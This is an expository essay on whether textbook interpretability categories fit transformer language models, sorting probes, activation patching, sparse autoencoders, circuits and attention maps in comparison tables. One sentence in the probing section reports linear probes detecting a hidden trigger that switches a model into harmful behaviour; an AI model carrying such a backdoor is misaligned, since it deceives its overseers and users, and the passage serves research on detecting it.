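# Do the categories of interpretability textbooks fit transformer language models?

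## The textbook categories and the parts of a transformer

Interpretable machine learning is the study of methods that help people understand what a machine-learning model does and why. Its textbooks classify these methods as intrinsic or post-hoc, local or global, and model-agnostic or model-specific. Students mostly learn these three distinctions from models that take tables of data and predict one number or one class. Many researchers now try to explain transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, by describing parts and steps inside them. It is an open question whether the three distinctions still give readers useful information about such explanations or mislead them about what has been explained.

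Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a logistic regression, which multiplies each column of an applicant's record by a fixed weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability of repayment. If income is measured in units of ten thousand dollars and has a weight of 0.4, each additional ten thousand dollars multiplies the predicted odds of repayment by e^0.4, or about 1.5, if the other columns stay the same. The weight is the explanation, and it belongs to a column that the bank named.

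A reader will complete the sentence "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna". GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, usually gets sentences of this pattern right too. Wang and colleagues, whose work *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) summarises, found the parts responsible by exchanging values inside the network and measuring how the output changed. Late in the process, a few attention heads, components that move information from one word to another, copy the name that has occurred only once. Nobody designed the heads to do this or labelled them, so the researchers had to work out what they do before using them in an explanation. In *Salience Maps* (2024), David Bau draws a related contrast for image classifiers between the layers, whose long computations are hard to follow, and the input pixels, which mean little individually.

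### The three distinctions

Christoph Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning* gives a widely used statement of the distinctions. Instructors teach from the book, and according to Molnar, researchers have cited it thousands of times. The section *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, in an earlier edition, presents each distinction as a question about a method.

Interpretability is intrinsic when it comes from restricting the complexity of the model, as with a short decision tree, and post-hoc when it comes from a method applied after training. In the third edition's *Methods Overview*, Molnar prefers the phrase "by design" to "intrinsic" and places the restriction in the learning algorithm. Ordinary least squares, for instance, can only return a model that is linear in its inputs. A model can be both, since an analyst can run a post-hoc method on a decision tree. A model that is interpretable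 by design can still be hard to understand. Molnar would call a model entirely interpretable only if it is about as simple as a very short tree. If a model has hundreds of coefficients, a person can still interpret each one but hardly the whole model.

An explanation is local if it concerns one prediction and global if it concerns the entire model's behaviour, and the earlier edition allows for cases in between. The third edition describes global methods more narrowly, as showing how features affect predictions on average across a dataset. Such an average doesn't describe everything the model computes, though for a small linear model the difference hardly matters.

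Model-agnostic methods examine only how a model's output changes when its inputs change, so they work on any model. Model-specific methods analyse parts of the model and work only for a particular class of models, as Gini importance does for random forests (collections of decision trees that vote). The definition thus ties the access a method needs to the range of models it fits. Molnar states this link explicitly in the earlier edition, where any method that outputs model internals is model-specific by definition.

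The third edition arranges all this as a tree:

- Interpretable by design: linear and logistic regression, decision trees, decision rules
- Post-hoc
  - Model-agnostic
    - Local: LIME, Shapley values, counterfactual explanations
    - Global: partial dependence, permutation importance, surrogate models
  - Model-specific: Gini importance for random forests; saliency maps and learned features for neural networks

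This tree divides only model-agnostic methods into local and global, whereas the earlier edition applied that distinction to every method. Methods that examine the inside of a neural network go on the model-specific branch, which is not divided further. Writers on transformers do not all accept even this placement. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) calls mechanistic work model-specific but contrasts it with post-hoc work.

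### Bikes, penguins and the classical methods

Tabular data has a row for each instance and a column for each feature. Molnar's book uses two such tables throughout, both introduced in the chapter *Data and Models*. One covers 728 days of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The task is to predict the number of rentals each day from the season, weather, temperature, humidity, wind speed, whether it was a holiday or a workday, and the number of rentals two days before. The other covers 333 penguins from the Palmer Archipelago in Antarctica, and the task is to predict each penguin's sex from its species, body mass, flipper length, and bill length and depth.

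Molnar trained several models on each dataset. On the bike data, the two models that are interpretable by design had the largest errors. The typical error (root mean squared) was 948 rentals for linear regression and 1,056 for a decision tree, compared with 852 for a support vector machine. On the penguin data, a logistic regression for each species did best, at 93% accuracy, so intrinsic interpretability does not always reduce accuracy on data of this size.

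Molnar wrote in an early edition that the book concentrates on tabular data and gives less room to vision and language. In the chapter *LIME*, Molnar does explain a text classifier, a deep decision tree trained on 1,956 YouTube comments to detect spam. But the tree's input is a table in which each column counts how often one word occurs in a comment, so the order of the words is lost before LIME is applied. For the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", LIME gives "channel!" a weight of about 6.2 towards spam.

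In all these tables, a person chose and named the columns before training, and each column means the same thing in every row. It therefore makes sense to ask of any model how temperature, for example, affects the prediction. Model-agnostic methods depend on this. In *Methods Overview*, Molnar, following Scholbeck and colleagues, describes these methods as four steps, abbreviated SIPA: sample from the data, intervene on the sample, predict, and aggregate.

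The steps are easiest to see in permutation importance. The analyst takes a sample of days and shuffles the temperatures among them, so a day in January may get a temperature from July. The model then predicts rentals for the altered rows, and the analyst compares its error with the error on the original rows. The more the error has grown, the more the model relied on temperature. The procedure is the same for a random forest and a support vector machine. *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the documentation of the popular Python library scikit-learn, defines the measure for "a given tabular dataset".

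The other classical methods are LIME, Shapley values, partial dependence and saliency maps. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes altered copies of one input, collects the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple model to those predictions, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. A Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is the average change in the prediction when a feature joins those already present, taken over every order in which the features could join. Partial dependence sets one column to the same value in every row, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. In the chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, the curve for temperature rises until about 20 degrees, flattens, and dips slightly around 30. A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by its relevance to a classification. In the simplest version, relevance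 is the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as the pixel changes.

LIME, Shapley values and saliency maps all produce attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature contributed to one output. A saliency map can be made from gradients, which requires access to the network's internals, or by hiding parts of the image and observing how the prediction changes, which does not (Molnar, *Saliency Maps*). Both approaches produce a map of the input. So even among the textbook's methods, one can use a network's internals and still give an explanation that doesn't describe them.

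Molnar concedes that the categories blur in other places as well. In a linear regression, multiply the value of a feature by its weight and subtract the average of that product over the data:

φⱼ = βⱼxⱼ − βⱼx̄ⱼ

Here βⱼ is the weight, xⱼ is the value in this row, and x̄ⱼ is the column's average. φⱼ is the feature's Shapley value. Running a post-hoc, model-agnostic method on a model that is interpretable by design gives the same numbers as reading its weights.

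### Inside a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. A last step converts the logits into probabilities, and the token with the highest logit gets the highest probability.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the description of the middle part that most later work builds on. First the model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that may be a few hundred entries long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting state of the token's residual stream. Each layer then takes the stream as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. A block consists of an attention layer and an MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron),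 and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) writes the two updates in a form that amounts to this:

y = x + Attention(x), then z = y + MLP(y)

The stream enters a block as x and leaves as z, which is the input to the next block. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the attention layer mixes information across tokens, while the MLP layer applies a nonlinear transformation to each token separately.

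An attention layer contains several heads that operate in parallel. For the current token, each head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one. These weights are the head's attention pattern. The head uses them to compute a weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens, then transforms the sum and adds the result to the current token's stream. Elhage and colleagues show that where a head takes information from and what it passes on depend on separate sets of parameters, so researchers can study them separately. In the sentence about the keys, a copying head at the final "to" puts most of its weight on "Anna", and what it adds to the stream raises the logit of "Anna". A model without attention could predict the next token only from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

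Since every layer adds its output, the final stream is the sum of the original vector and everything that the heads and MLP layers contributed. The loan model's score is also a sum, but each of its terms belongs to a named column, while the entries of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The effect of entry 217 therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. They had made much less progress on MLP layers, and their worked analyses cover toy models with at most two layers and no MLP layers. GPT-3, a large model of the time, had 96 layers with both heads and MLP layers.

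### Learned features, circuits and the tools for finding them

If the given axes mean nothing, researchers need other units. The usual candidate is the learned feature, a property that the network represents internally. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in the space of activations, the values a network computes on a given input. In the textbook, a feature is instead a column of the data, which exists before the model does, whereas researchers have to find learned features in the trained network. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a study of the field's vocabulary and history, list "feature" among the terms that researchers use with several meanings. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, add that what a network represents need not have any natural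 description in human language.

The simplest case would be a single neuron for each property. Barez and colleagues imagine a neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue" and nearly inactive elsewhere, and whose value can be changed to shift the output towards or away from blue things. Real neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by representing them with overlapping sets of neurons.

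Suppose, for example, that three features lie in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so the three must interfere. When one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along each of the other two directions is −0.5, and a threshold at zero removes this false signal. When two are active together, the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore causes little error when features seldom occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes it as a way for sparse features to share dimensions, with interference as the drawback.

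A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour, such as the set of heads that together produce "Anna". Saphra and Wiegreffe note that researchers commonly also require the subset to closely reproduce the full model's performance on the task. This is one way to measure faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes.

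A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. High accuracy shows that the property is recoverable from the activations at that point, but does not show whether the network uses it. Barez and colleagues cite linear probes that could tell almost perfectly whether a hidden trigger had switched a language model into harmful behaviour, but stress that a gap remained between detecting the trigger's internal trace and removing the behaviour.

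Activation patching is the standard way to test for use. A researcher runs the model on the sentence about Anna and stores the output of one head at the last token. The researcher then runs the model on the same sentence with "Maria" in place of "Anna", overwriting that head's output with the stored value. If this raises the logit of "Anna" relative to that of "Maria", the head carries information about which name to produce. The definition in *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) uses the reverse procedure, which puts a corrupted value into the original run and measures how much the prediction changes.

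Patching many pairs of sentences and averaging the results looks much like SIPA (sample, intervene, predict, aggregate), except that patching changes a value inside the network, while permutation importance changes a column of the data. As with any average over a sample, the result depends on which inputs were sampled. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats patching as a test of causal relevance for a behaviour on a specified distribution of inputs. A head that matters in sentences about office keys may do something else in computer code.

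Patching requires a choice of what to patch, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can supply candidates finer than whole heads or layers. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations of the model under study as a few active learned features. The basic version computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b), then x̂ = Df + c

where x is an activation vector, ReLU sets negative values to zero, f holds the strengths of the features and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to keep x̂ close to x and, by means of a penalty, most entries of f at zero. The list f is longer than x, so that features in superposition can have an entry each; this is what *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) means by an overcomplete basis. Each column of D is a direction in the model's activations. A person or another language model then reads the passages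 on which an entry is most active and proposes a name for it.

Researchers name features after an SAE has extracted them, and the names are hypotheses. Barez and colleagues warn that many SAE features may play no causal role or may be illusory. Good reconstruction does not rule this out, because an SAE can reconstruct activations well from directions that the model never uses as units.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

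Researchers commonly classify all of these tools as mechanistic interpretability. Elhage and colleagues were the first to define the term explicitly, as the attempt to reverse engineer a transformer's computations, as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. The term has since come into wider use, and Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses of it.

In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it discovers causal mechanisms linking a network's input to its output at the level of its intermediate representations. For example, a model may predict "B" after the sequence "ABABA". Some attention heads locate an earlier "A" while others attend to the token that came after it, and together these induction heads explain how the model can continue the pattern. This sense excludes tests that use only inputs and outputs, as well as studies that only correlate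 activations with properties of the text. In the broad technical sense, any description of a model's activations or weights is mechanistic, whether or not anyone has shown a causal role.

The remaining two senses are cultural. In the narrow one, "mechanistic" describes work from a particular community, which formed around concerns about AI safety and for some years published mainly on blogs and forums. The label depends more on who did the work than on how they did it. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention an influential guide in which Neel Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, a technique that edits facts in a model and itself relies on activation patching. The broad cultural sense covers all of AI interpretability, especially for language models, now that many researchers outside the original community have adopted the name.

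The origin of the term partly explains this drift. Chris Olah coined it in 2020, in a series of articles on image classifiers he wrote with other OpenAI researchers. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, machine learning then mostly meant vision, and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps. Doubts about those maps were growing. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues had tested whether saliency methods respond to the model and its training data at all, and some failed, as Molnar recounts in *Saliency Maps*. Olah has confirmed several times that he wanted a term that would distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods.

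That contrast was sharp in vision, but language researchers had never relied as heavily on saliency. They were already using probes, attention maps and interventions on single neurons when Olah's group turned to transformers. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) likewise describes two communities that developed largely unaware of each other. The mechanistic community later readopted gradient-based attribution, so the contrast no longer separates the groups. But a map of which inputs mattered is still different from an account of the steps that turned them into an output. The textbook tree doesn't make this distinction, since gradient-based saliency maps and circuit analysis are both applied after training and both use the network's internals.

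From here on, "mechanistic interpretability" has its narrow technical sense of research that explains a network's behaviour by the causal steps inside it, except where an author's looser use is noted. Barez and colleagues use nearly the same definition, with two criteria: the research must engage with the model's internals, and its causal claims must rest on intervention. By that standard, a probe or an SAE yields a mechanistic finding only after someone has intervened on the direction it identifies and observed the effect on behaviour. Some researchers also require a complete causal path from input to output. That definition would exclude most early work in the field, including the work on induction heads, which doesn't explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern.

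## Sorting transformer methods by the textbook definitions

The table below tests the three distinctions by applying them to eight kinds of explanation that a researcher could produce for the sentence about Anna, Tom and the keys. The definitions come from the third edition of Molnar's book.

Token-level Shapley values treat each token as a feature. An attention map shows one head's attention pattern on one text. The logit lens applies the model's last step to the residual stream after a middle layer, which shows the token the model would rank highest if it skipped the remaining layers. A prompt-specific attribution graph traces how the learned features active on one prompt influence each other and the output.

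"Both" marks a cell where two opposite labels fit, and "neither" a cell where no label does.

| Explanation | Intrinsic or post-hoc | Local or global | Model-agnostic or model-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level Shapley values | Post-hoc: the analyst starts from a finished model | Local: one prediction | Model-agnostic: needs only the outputs for altered inputs |
| Attention map | Both: the model computes the weights anyway, but nobody restricted it to make it understandable | Local: one prompt | Model-specific: needs attention heads |
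| Linear probe | Post-hoc: the researcher trains a classifier afterwards | Neither: concerns what activations contain, not an output | Both: needs internals, but works on any neural network |
| Logit lens | Post-hoc: reads a finished model | Local: one prediction at an intermediate stage | Model-specific: needs a residual stream that the last step can read |
| Activation patching | Post-hoc: intervenes on a finished model | Both: one pair of sentences, or an average over many | Both: needs internals, but works on any neural network |
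| Task circuit | Post-hoc: the researcher searches a finished model | Neither: covers all prompts of one kind | Both: needs internals, but the search works on any neural network |
| SAE features | Post-hoc: the researcher trains a second network afterwards | Neither: lists what a layer represents, not what it does to outputs | Both: needs internals, but works on any neural network |
| Attribution graph for one prompt | Post-hoc: analyses a finished model | Local: one prediction | Model-specific: researchers build it around a transformer's layers |

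Nine of the 24 cells lack a single label, and the reasons differ from column to column.

Seven of the eight explanations are clearly post-hoc, so the label is accurate but distinguishes almost none of them. It is more useful to a bank choosing between a small decision tree and a random forest explained with LIME. In *Methods Overview*, Molnar describes the tree's model and its interpretation as merged into one layer, while a model-agnostic method adds a separate layer on top. The added layer can misrepresent the model, so the bank learns from the label that the explanation could be wrong. Users of language models seldom have this choice. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) puts most techniques for these models in the post-hoc category, and *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) labels 20 of the 24 methods in its overview table post-hoc.

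The attention map is the exception. A transformer computes its attention weights as part of making a prediction, so reading them resembles reading the coefficients of a regression. But nobody trains a transformer under the restriction that interpretability by design requires. By Molnar's wording, the attention map therefore fits better under "post-hoc", and classifying it is the mildest of the nine problems.

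The local/global column contains the hardest cases. Both of Molnar's definitions are about predictions. A probe that recognises nouns from one layer's activations doesn't explain any prediction, single or average, because the model may never use what the probe has found. Similarly, a researcher can list the SAE features active on a prompt, but the list doesn't explain an output until someone has connected a feature to that output.

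A circuit explains outputs, but only for one kind of sentence. The heads that produce "Anna" account for many predictions but only a tiny part of what GPT-2 Small can do. Molnar's *Methods Overview* partly addresses this by letting an analyst run a global method on a subset of the data, which gives a "group-wise" or "regional" explanation. A circuit is regional in this sense, though the textbook tree has no branch for it.

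Molnar makes another distinction that would fit better, but applies it only to models that are interpretable by design. A person may understand such a model as a whole, some of its parts, or its individual predictions. Learned features and circuits are parts, so adding a level for parts to the post-hoc branch would give every "neither" in the table a label.

The problem in the last column is that Molnar ties the access a method needs to the range of models it works on. This link holds for Gini importance, which reads the splits of decision trees, because only tree-based models have splits. It fails for probes. In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works on the insides of neural networks, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) point out that a probe can use any inner representation from any model. Patching, circuit searches and SAEs also need little more than internal values to read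 or overwrite. These methods are specific to neural networks when compared with a method for random forests, but general among neural networks.

Molnar's labels apply to methods, whereas a circuit or a set of SAE features is a result about one trained model. A method can be general even though each of its results holds for a single set of weights. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* argues that mechanistic techniques depend on a model's architecture and so do not generalise between types of model. This is true of a finding such as which heads copy names in GPT-2 Small, but not of circuit analysis as a procedure, which researchers used on image classifiers before they turned to transformers.

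### Ten taxonomies compared

Researchers already disagreed about these labels when circuit analysis of language models had barely begun. In *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2021) examined ten published taxonomies, including Molnar's, and found each redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Most of the ten distinguish local from global methods and intrinsic from post-hoc methods.

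Søgaard's main complaint is that "post-hoc" has two meanings. A gradient-based saliency map for one classification is post-hoc because it comes after inference, the run in which the model produces its output. A probe is post-hoc because it comes after training and adds a training phase of its own. Søgaard concludes that local methods are post-hoc relative to an inference and global methods are post-hoc relative to training, so a taxonomy that sorts methods both as local or global and as post-hoc or not is inconsistent.

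This is a weaker objection to Molnar than it looks. Molnar defines post-hoc methods as those applied after training, and a saliency map for a finished classifier fits that definition too. Other authors do conflate two meanings of "post-hoc", after training and after inference. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) defines post-hoc methods as "applied after model training and inference". The ambiguity also explains why attention maps are hard to classify. Attention weights are computed after training but during inference, so they are post-hoc only in the first sense.

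Researchers use different labels for asking a language model to explain its own answer. *Triadic Fusion* lists prompting for a justification under post-hoc methods. Räuker and colleagues discuss the same practice under self-explaining models, which they count as intrinsic. Palikhe and colleagues have no intrinsic category in their table and label such methods "prompt-time". Each choice is reasonable. The practice fits the post-hoc label because the model has already finished training, and it fits the intrinsic label because the model writes the explanation itself, sometimes in the same output as the answer.

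Søgaard also describes cases that are hard to classify as intrinsic or post-hoc, even if "post-hoc" means only "after training". His hypothetical example is a probe trained during the last epoch, or pass through the data, of the model's own training. A real example is TracIn, which estimates the influence of training examples from checkpoints, copies of the model saved at various stages of training.

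The distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods has a different defect, which is that what counts as specific changes as state-of-the-art models change. Søgaard asks how to classify a method that applies to all known models but not to all possible ones. For example, a technique for displaying attention weights applied to few models when attention layers were rare. The same technique now works on most of the leading language models.

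He also finds the distinction partly redundant. Model-agnostic methods are always post-hoc, because building interpretability into training requires a compatible architecture. Molnar's third edition avoids this overlap by placing model-agnostic methods on the post-hoc branch. Søgaard adds that all model-agnostic methods give explanations in terms of input features. A model-agnostic explanation of "Anna" therefore cannot mention a head, a layer or a learned feature, which is the most useful thing someone reading about transformers can learn from the label.

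Six explanation methods appeared in more than one of the taxonomies. The taxonomies agreed on how to classify Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, which trace an output back towards the input, but disagreed on the other four: LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation, influence functions (which estimate the effect of a training example) and TCAV (which measures how much a concept such as "striped" matters to a class). The disagreement over LIME was slight, since one survey called it both local and global while the others called it local. The sample is small and includes no circuit methods. Still, these disagreements make it hard to attribute the problems in the first table to the novelty of transformers.

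### The table under Søgaard's definitions

Søgaard retains the words "local" and "global" but defines them by how a method works. A method is global if and only if it contains an inductive function, a step that fits new parameters by minimising an objective over the model and a sample of inputs. A probe at layer i contains such a step. It picks the parameters v that minimise

Σₓ ℓ(v(wᵢ(x)), y(x))

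The sum runs over the inputs x in the sample. Here wᵢ(x) is the model's activation at layer i, y(x) is the label a researcher wants to predict (noun or not, for example), and ℓ measures the error. Any method without a fitting step is local. Reading an attention weight requires no fitting and only one input, whereas a global method typically needs a representative sample of the data.

He replaces the distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc methods with one between forward and backward methods. Forward methods use what a network computes from input to output, while backward methods send gradients or relevance scores from the output back towards the input. The eight explanations then fall into the following categories.

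| Explanation | Local or global | Forward or backward | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level Shapley values | Local or global | Forward | Local if the analyst averages over orders of tokens, global on a strict reading if a regression estimates the values |
| Attention map | Local | Forward | Reads weights from one run |
| Linear probe | Global | Forward | Fits a classifier to activations |
| Logit lens | Local | Forward | Reuses the model's own last step |
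| Activation patching | Local | Forward | Only runs the model, with one value replaced |
| Task circuit | Local or global | Either | Local if patching alone identified the parts, global if the researcher trained a mask to select them |
| SAE features | Global | Forward | Fits a second network to activations |
| Attribution graph for one prompt | Global | Backward, where gradients supply the links | Relies on learned features from a network fitted to a large sample |

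Under Søgaard's definitions, probes and SAE features, which had no label under the textbook definitions, are clearly global. But "local" and "global" no longer mean what Molnar's readers expect. An attribution graph that explains a single prediction is global, while a patching result averaged over a thousand pairs of sentences is local. Søgaard intends this, and states that his definition does not depend on whether a method describes one inference or a general tendency, because any local method can be applied to many inputs and its results aggregated.

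A reader can still tell from Søgaard's label whether an explanation rests on something a researcher has fitted. This matters for an attribution graph because its units come from a trained network that could have captured the model's activations badly, even though the graph may look like a direct reading of one computation. He concludes from this that an explanation with a fitted part can be faithful only up to the expected error of the fit, and only on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sample used for fitting.

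His scheme also has trouble with borderline cases. LIME fits a linear model, so by the definition it should be global, but he lists it as local, presumably because its sample consists of altered copies of one input and does not need to represent the data. LIME would then have one mark of a global method, a fitting step, but lack the other, a representative sample. Shapley values have the same problem. La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, describes SHAP, the usual software for computing them, as training a surrogate model on altered inputs, as LIME does. But an analyst can estimate the same values without a fitted model by averaging over orders of tokens.

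The classification matters because Søgaard concludes that only global methods can be unfaithful. He argues that local methods only read off quantities, which people may misinterpret. If LIME is local, his argument implies that it cannot be unfaithful, yet it approximates the model with a simpler one that may be wrong. In *Methods Overview*, Molnar regards LIME and SHAP as a kind of model on top of the model being explained, so he doubts that they suit high-stakes justification.

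Activation patching does not fit perfectly either. The formal definition of a forward function allows changes to the input, such as deleting a word, before the network runs, but patching changes a value partway through the run. The definition could easily be extended, but it currently omits the intervention most typical of mechanistic work.

### Where recent authors place mechanistic work

Authors who apply the textbook definitions directly classify transformer methods as post-hoc and model-specific. Molnar's *Methods Overview* puts learned features in this category, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's *Unboxing the Black Box* puts all of mechanistic interpretability there.

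Kowalska and Kwaśnicka then sort the techniques within the field by their own criteria: the scope of the analysis, its task (such as finding a circuit), and whether the researcher only observes the network or also intervenes. They use "scope" in two senses. In their overview of explainable AI, it separates explanations of one prediction from explanations of overall behaviour. In their taxonomy of mechanistic methods, it means the part of the network under study, from a single neuron to a circuit, so a circuit has a broad scope even if it works on one narrow task.

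The same shift occurs in a much larger review. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, surveyed 337 articles on what transformers know about syntax and annotated the 140 they classed as mechanistic, a looser use of the word covering any study of a model's internal dynamics. Their "locality" annotation runs from global representations such as the residual stream down to individual neurons. They report that post-hoc analysis at a global level clearly dominates. This means that most of these studies examine large components, but a student who knows Molnar's definitions would take it to mean that most of them explain models in general.

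Other surveys use "mechanistic" where a textbook would use "global". *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) divides its subject into local explainability, which concerns particular predictions, and mechanistic interpretability, which concerns inner workings. It attributes the combined heading "global/mechanistic explanation" to an earlier survey by Singh and colleagues. The two categories can overlap, since the attribution graph for one prompt concerns both inner workings and a particular prediction.

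Palikhe and colleagues label mechanistic methods individually. They classify ROME, a fact-editing technique, as local and ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for circuits, as global. A circuit for one task thus gets the label that Molnar uses for a model's average behaviour across a dataset. They label one probing study local, several global, and one both.

#### A third category

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) treats mechanistic interpretability as a third approach, alongside inherent and post-hoc interpretability. In their account, post-hoc methods explain individual predictions of a finished model by attribution or local approximation. Mechanistic research reverse-engineers how a model solves a class of problems and has to establish its claims by causal intervention. They therefore count attention maps as post-hoc and head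 ablation as mechanistic. Ablating a head means replacing its output with zero, or with its average over a dataset, and measuring how much the model's performance drops. Both techniques start from a trained model, so Molnar's definition does not separate them.

Good evidence supports separating them. Kadem and Zheng recount how Jain and Wallace found attention weights that differed dramatically from the model's own but led to the same predictions. Serrano and Smith found that attention weights correlated only weakly with gradient-based measures of importance, and that removing the most heavily attended tokens often changed little. Michel and colleagues ablated the 144 heads of BERT, an early transformer from Google, and found that most contributed minimally. The heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the important ones.

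An attention map and an ablation can therefore support quite different claims about the same head, and a scheme that classifies both as "post-hoc, model-specific" doesn't show the difference. Kadem and Zheng show it by redefining "post-hoc" to imply that a method describes behaviour without necessarily revealing its mechanism. They also warn that their categories overlap, since an attention map can be one step in a mechanistic analysis.

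*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, classifies probes, SAEs and causal interventions as post-hoc, together with attribution. It says post-hoc methods are all limited by their reliance on auxiliary approximations instead of the model's own computation. This is true of SAEs, because the activations they reconstruct differ from the originals. But patching runs the model itself with one value changed, and the survey acknowledges that interventions partly avoid the problem. The error comes from what a researcher adds to the model and has little to do with when the analysis is done.

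#### Attention weights and the case for other distinctions

Researchers disagree about whether attention analysis is intrinsic or post-hoc. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025), which covers 31 studies of clinical decision support, lists attention weights in transformers as intrinsic. Kadem and Zheng call them post-hoc. Räuker and colleagues discuss tokens and attention under a heading that names both categories. They define intrinsic techniques to include those that "come with natural interpretations", a much weaker condition than Molnar's restriction on the learning algorithm.

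La Rosa calls the analysis of attention patterns in transformers a "post-hoc intrinsic method". The two terms are compatible because he uses two distinctions where others use one. He contrasts post-hoc methods with self-explainable networks, whose architecture includes components that help explain the results. He contrasts intrinsic methods, which exploit a model's inner workings, with extrinsic ones, which rely on external means such as surrogate models. Separating timing from means makes attention analysis easy to classify. An SAE is harder to classify because it is an external network built to reveal a model's inner workings. La Rosa also counts gradients as external means, whereas Molnar classes gradient-based saliency maps as model-specific.

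Some authors give the textbook distinctions a smaller role. Räuker and colleagues sort methods first by the part of the network they explain (weights, neurons, subnetworks or internal representations) and then by whether they are intrinsic or post-hoc, because how a technique operates on a network usually matters more to an engineer than whether it does so during or after training. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) goes further and looks for approaches outside the intrinsic and post-hoc traditions, arguing that researchers in both took faithfulness for granted.

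### Careless use or a faulty scheme

Molnar anticipates the objection that the categories overlap. Under the heading "The lines are blurred", *Methods Overview* notes that an analyst must transform the coefficients of a logistic regression to obtain odds ratios, and compute marginal effects to interpret the model in terms of probabilities. Computing marginal effects arguably applies a post-hoc method to a model that is interpretable by design. Boosted tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many trees, do not normally count as interpretable, but if the analyst limits each tree to a single split, the ensemble becomes something like a generalized additive model, a sum of separate effects for each feature. Molnar advises embracing the fuzziness and mixing approaches freely.

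In these examples, a model or method falls between two labels that both make sense. The same is true of attention maps and of patching, which a researcher can apply to one pair of sentences or a thousand. Probes and SAE features present a different difficulty because they don't explain predictions. Accepting a blurred line between explaining one prediction and explaining average predictions therefore doesn't help classify them.

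Speith (2022) gives a fuller defence in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*. He reviewed eleven papers published between 2019 and 2021 and found that the three textbook distinctions were the only overarching feature they shared. In his view, the field is too varied for a single taxonomy to be useful to everyone, so each should be judged by its purpose. People developing methods benefit from categories based on how a method extracts information, while people choosing a method for an application are better served by categories based on its result, such as feature importance or examples. The three distinctions suit people who want an overview.

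Speith accepts that one method may belong to several categories, but objects when overlapping categories are presented as mutually exclusive. He also attributes part of the disagreement between taxonomies to vocabulary. LIME appears in his comparison as a surrogate model, as explanation by simplification and as feature importance, but "simplification" and "surrogate" are names for the same idea. Vocabulary does not explain every disagreement. One taxonomy calls DeepLIFT perturbation-based and integrated gradients gradient-based, while another roughly reverses these labels.

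Where two labels are too coarse, he points to intermediate levels that Sokol and Flach had proposed. "Cohort" comes between local and global, and "model-class-specific" between model-specific and model-agnostic. In the first table, "cohort" would describe a circuit for one kind of sentence, and "model-class-specific" would describe probes, patching, circuit searches and SAEs. If patching may be both local and global, and Molnar's wording settles how to classify the attention map, two of the nine problem cells remain. Both are in the local-or-global category, one for probes and one for SAE features, and they need a level for parts of a model.

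So the scheme can be repaired easily, and many of the conflicts among surveys have other causes, such as carelessness. The clearest example is the survey by Gambetti and colleagues. Its abstract reports that more than 80% of the studies used post-hoc, model-agnostic approaches "such as SHAP and Grad-CAM", but its body lists Grad-CAM as model-specific. The body is right by Molnar's definition, because Grad-CAM needs a network's gradients. As a result, readers can't tell from the 80% figure how many of the studies used a method that ignores the model's internals.

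Authors often use the same word for different distinctions. "Global" can refer to average behaviour, a fitted component or a large part of the network, and "post-hoc" can mean after training, after inference or without causal evidence. Each author may be consistent, but a learner who has memorised one set of definitions has no reason to suspect that an author is using another. Authors can prevent this confusion by defining each term where they use it.

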